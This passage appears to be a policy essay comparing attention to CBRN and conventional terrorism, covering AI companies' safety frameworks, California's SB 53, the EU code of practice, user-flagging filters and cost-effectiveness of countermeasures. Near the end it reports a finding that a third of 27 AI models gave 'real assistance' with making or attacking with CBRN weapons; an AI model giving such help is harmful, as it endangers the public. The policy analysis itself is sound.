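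Historians still argue about why the United States invaded, and fear of terrorist weapons was not the only reason. The case also partly involves a mistaken belief that a state had weapons, which is different from overestimating what terrorists can do. But the comparison should include the harm and expense of a response as well as those of an attack. Securing fissile material is worthwhile even if nuclear terrorism is very unlikely, because it costs relatively little and endangers nobody. A war needs much stronger evidence because it is certain to kill many people.

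### Speculation against evidence

In *Possible Is Not Plausible*, Arnold and Mauroni (2026) think American policy is repeating the mistake. They call current discussion of CBRN weapons "so fantastical as to be unserious". They complain that hypothetical biological weapons made with AI dominate the headlines while Russia keeps using a chemical agent in Ukraine.

Arnold and Mauroni trace the problem to the years after September 11, when people from other fields took over the debate with untested scenarios. Since then the United States has also lost much of what brought technical specialists and policymakers together. Congress ended an annual report on counterproliferation in 2013, the Defense Department closed an advisory committee in 2019, and organisers cancelled a series of conferences after 2023. Arnold and Mauroni want clearer collaboration with companies and researchers, and they want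 officials to use data on current trends more often.

This is an argument for better evidence about CBRN weapons, not for moving money to countering guns and bombs. Most of the examples also involve states, so officials may learn little about terrorists from the trends they are urged to follow. The call for data is still reasonable, though it has become harder to meet since the government cut its support for terrorism databases.

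Both sides of this argument cite the September 11 attacks. The 9/11 Commission blamed a failure of imagination. Ben Buchanan, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, told the House committee that AI presents "a similar kind of challenge", because the government had struggled to take seriously a threat that did not fit its categories. *The 9/11 Lesson for AI* (Lawson, 2026) argues that officials had too much imagination. Lawson, who wrote reports for a database of chemical and biological incidents as an intern in 1999, remembers officials worrying about so many exotic dangers, including biological and cyber terrorism, that they did not know which to concentrate on.

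In Bergen's account, which fits neither version neatly, the CIA had imagined a large al-Qaeda attack and warned of one. Senior officials gave the warnings too little weight because they were thinking about states. If that is right, the officials lacked a good way of weighing the evidence they had, and more or less imagination would not necessarily have helped.

The best reply to Arnold and Mauroni is that the evidence may come too late to act on. Bergen quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1962 that planners tend "to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". In the summer of 2001, anyone waiting for a precedent before worrying about an attack that killed thousands would have started worrying only after September 11.

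*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that traditional high-risk industries became safer partly by learning from accidents. This works only if people can recover from each accident and correct the fault before the next. It could fail for AI if a disaster were global or irreversible, or if AI improved faster than safeguards did.

Schelling's warning is a good reason not to dismiss a threat for being new, but it doesn't help anyone choose among the enormous number of unfamiliar threats that are possible. A sensible compromise is to ask for evidence that a barrier is falling, but not that an attack has already succeeded. Falling prices, a group's failed attempts and trials with novices can all be evidence of this. JNIM's first drone attack in Mali was harmless, and three years later the latest count was 187. The compromise is less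 reassuring for biological weapons, because the Japanese authorities didn't notice Aum Shinrikyo's first failures.

### Why AI rules single out CBRN weapons

Twelve AI companies have published safety frameworks since a 2024 summit in Seoul. These policies cover which risks a company will test for and what it will do if a model becomes too dangerous. Stelling and colleagues found that the frameworks tend to focus on categories chosen in advance, such as CBRN weapons and cyberattacks.

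Anthropic has two thresholds, a lower one for help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel ones. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats that model as having reached the lower threshold. Two months later, it judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz described in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). A guide to making a gun would not cross either threshold, however good it was.

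Laws now rely on such frameworks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one, with fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model doing one of a few listed things. The list includes expert-level help with a CBRN weapon but not with a conventional weapon, even if the number of victims is the same.

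In the European Union, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which obliges them to give their frameworks to the AI Office. Every signatory must assess the risks from CBRN weapons, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks on a similar scale, which could include conventional weapons, but the code does not require companies to assess them by default.

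There are good reasons to focus on CBRN weapons. The worst biological attack could kill far more people than any shooting or bombing, and the main barrier to it is skill, which an AI model might supply. Few people have a legitimate need for detailed advice on making a CBRN weapon, so a model can refuse to give it without inconveniencing many users. Lawmakers also had an existing category to use, with established treaties and definitions.

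The ready-made category shares some faults with the term "weapons of mass destruction", since it groups small chemical attacks with epidemics and leaves out large bombs. The frameworks also do little to correct for what the list omits. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and all scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept. Without a stated limit, a company can't show that it has put its effort where the risk is greatest. (Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.)

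### Should conventional weapons get equal attention?

Ryan Brobst thinks the companies have the balance wrong. Writing in Breaking Defense, he makes three recommendations:

- Companies should give conventional threats a similar level of importance to CBRN threats, hire experts on terrorism and conventional weapons, and consider the probability of each threat as well as its magnitude.
- They should work with police and intelligence agencies to identify accounts that people use for illicit activities, even if no single conversation breaks the company's rules.
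- They should strengthen safeguards on requests about conventional weapons systems. Brobst considers this the most important of the three.

He also appeals to the companies' own interests. AI is already unpopular with much of the American public, and a major attack involving AI could lead to hasty and unpredictable regulation.

One objection, based on severity, is that a very small rise in the yearly chance of a huge epidemic could add as many expected deaths as a 10% increase in conventional terrorism, so it may not be right to assign similar numbers of staff to each. Severity is a much better reason to prioritize biological weapons than chemical ones. Brobst points out that explosives have often killed more people than the worst chemical terrorist attack, and a company would find it hard to justify strict rules on every toxic chemical and lax ones on explosives by severity alone.

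Another objection is that a safeguard can prevent only the harm that AI would add. Most of what a gunman needs to know is easy to find elsewhere, so a chatbot's refusal would hinder him very little. Brobst replies that people are more likely to use information when it is easier to access, even if it was already public. Boko Haram's use of chatbots gives this some support, though nobody has measured how much difference the chatbots made.

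False alarms are a practical difficulty with the third recommendation, because hunters, soldiers, novelists, historians and engineers also ask about conventional weapons. The figures below are invented, and are based on a filter that catches 90 per cent of the questions from people planning an attack and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest.

| | Common subject | Narrow subject |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
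| From people planning an attack | 10 | 10 |
| Correctly flagged | 9 | 9 |
| Wrongly flagged | About 10,000 | About 100 |
| Share of flags that are correct | About 1 in 1,100 | About 1 in 12 |

The filter is equally accurate in both columns. A reviewer could reasonably read every flag on the narrow subject, but on the common subject they would spend nearly all their time reading about deer hunting and military history. A company could make the filter less sensitive, but it would then miss more of the people it was meant to find.

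For conventional weapons, a user's intent is therefore more informative than the subject of the question. Plotters often reveal their plans, so a company that acts when a user describes a plan to hurt people would help against guns and knives as well as chemicals. This policy is narrower than Brobst's second recommendation, that companies identify accounts even when the conversations break no rule. The broader policy might uncover more plots, but it would also expose many people who are only angry, curious or writing fiction, and some of them would stop asking questions they had every right to ask.

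Hiring experts on conventional terrorism seems the easiest recommendation to defend, because it is cheap for a large AI company and would help with the weakness that Stelling and colleagues found in the search for risks outside the usual categories. It should add to the work on CBRN weapons rather than replace it, because that work is far from finished. According to Bergen, the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism queried 27 AI models in 2026 and concluded that a third gave "real assistance" with making a CBRN weapon or planning an attack with one.

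### Measures that help against every weapon

The largest risk isn't always the best place to spend the next dollar. What matters is how much harm the money would prevent:

**harm prevented = expected harm × share that the measure prevents**

If a familiar weapon is expected to cause 5,000 deaths a year, a new programme that prevents 1 per cent of them saves 50 lives. If a rare weapon is expected to cause 1,000 deaths a year, a programme at the same price that prevents 20 per cent of them saves 200 lives, so it is the better choice even though it addresses the smaller risk.

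This calculation needs an estimate of expected harm, which nobody has for the rarest weapons. To deal with this uncertainty, Jackson recommends combining prevention with measures that limit the damage. Prevention can avert all the damage from an attack, but it fails completely if the attackers do something unexpected. Measures that limit the damage have "a lower, but more certain, payoff", because they work against many kinds of attack. For example, an airline can screen passengers and also reinforce luggage containers, so that safety doesn't depend entirely on the screening.

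Jackson would judge each mix of measures by how well it performs across a range of possible futures. The assessment should include any harm to privacy and civil liberties, and any benefits unrelated to terrorism.

General measures do well when the threat is uncertain. For example, one measure might prevent 20 per cent of the harm from every kind of weapon, while another that costs the same prevents 90 per cent of the harm from a single kind. The specific measure is better only if that weapon accounts for more than about 22 per cent (0.2 ÷ 0.9) of all expected harm. Reasonable estimates for biological or nuclear terrorism fall on both sides of that threshold, but the general measure prevents 20 per cent of the harm whichever estimate is correct.

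| Measure | Which attacks it helps against | Value without terrorism |
|---|---|---|
| Tips, informants and investigations | All, but least against someone who works alone and tells nobody | Prevents other violent crime |
| Emergency medicine | All, but much less for an epidemic or a nuclear explosion | Treats accidents and illness every day |
| Gun licensing | Shootings | Can reduce other gun deaths |
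| A vaccine | Usually one disease | High if the disease also occurs naturally |
| Securing fissile material | Nuclear | Helps keep nuclear weapons from spreading to more states |

Britain's policy follows much of Jackson's reasoning. According to the guide to its risk register, the government prepares for consequences that many risks share, such as harm to health and the loss of essential services. It therefore maintains national stockpiles and expert response teams for use in any emergency. The joint exercise the government described combined a release of CBRN material with improvised explosives so that agencies could practise for both. Emergency services also regularly deal with small releases of hazardous substances, which helps them prepare.

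General measures are weakest against the most extreme attacks. Emergency medicine, for example, works well when the number of patients is limited and the hospitals are intact. In the register's pandemic scenario, half the population falls ill and health services face extra demand for several years. A city hit by a nuclear explosion might have few working hospitals. Spending the whole budget on general measures would be good preparation for the attacks that happen most years but not for the worst ones.

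The case for preparing against epidemics doesn't depend much on terrorism. British officials put the chance of a catastrophic pandemic within five years at 5 to 25 per cent, without assuming that anybody causes it deliberately. Being able to develop and distribute a vaccine quickly would be worth paying for even if biological terrorism were impossible. A vaccine against a disease that no longer circulates is harder to justify, because its value depends almost entirely on the chance of a deliberate or accidental release.

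Nuclear terrorism is the clearest case for a measure aimed at one type of weapon. Doctors can do little for most of the people a nuclear explosion would kill, and no vaccine or licence would help. But guarding fissile material blocks every route to a nuclear bomb. A terrorist who can't get the material will probably turn to a conventional weapon, which would kill far fewer people. Police and hospitals already prepare for conventional attacks.
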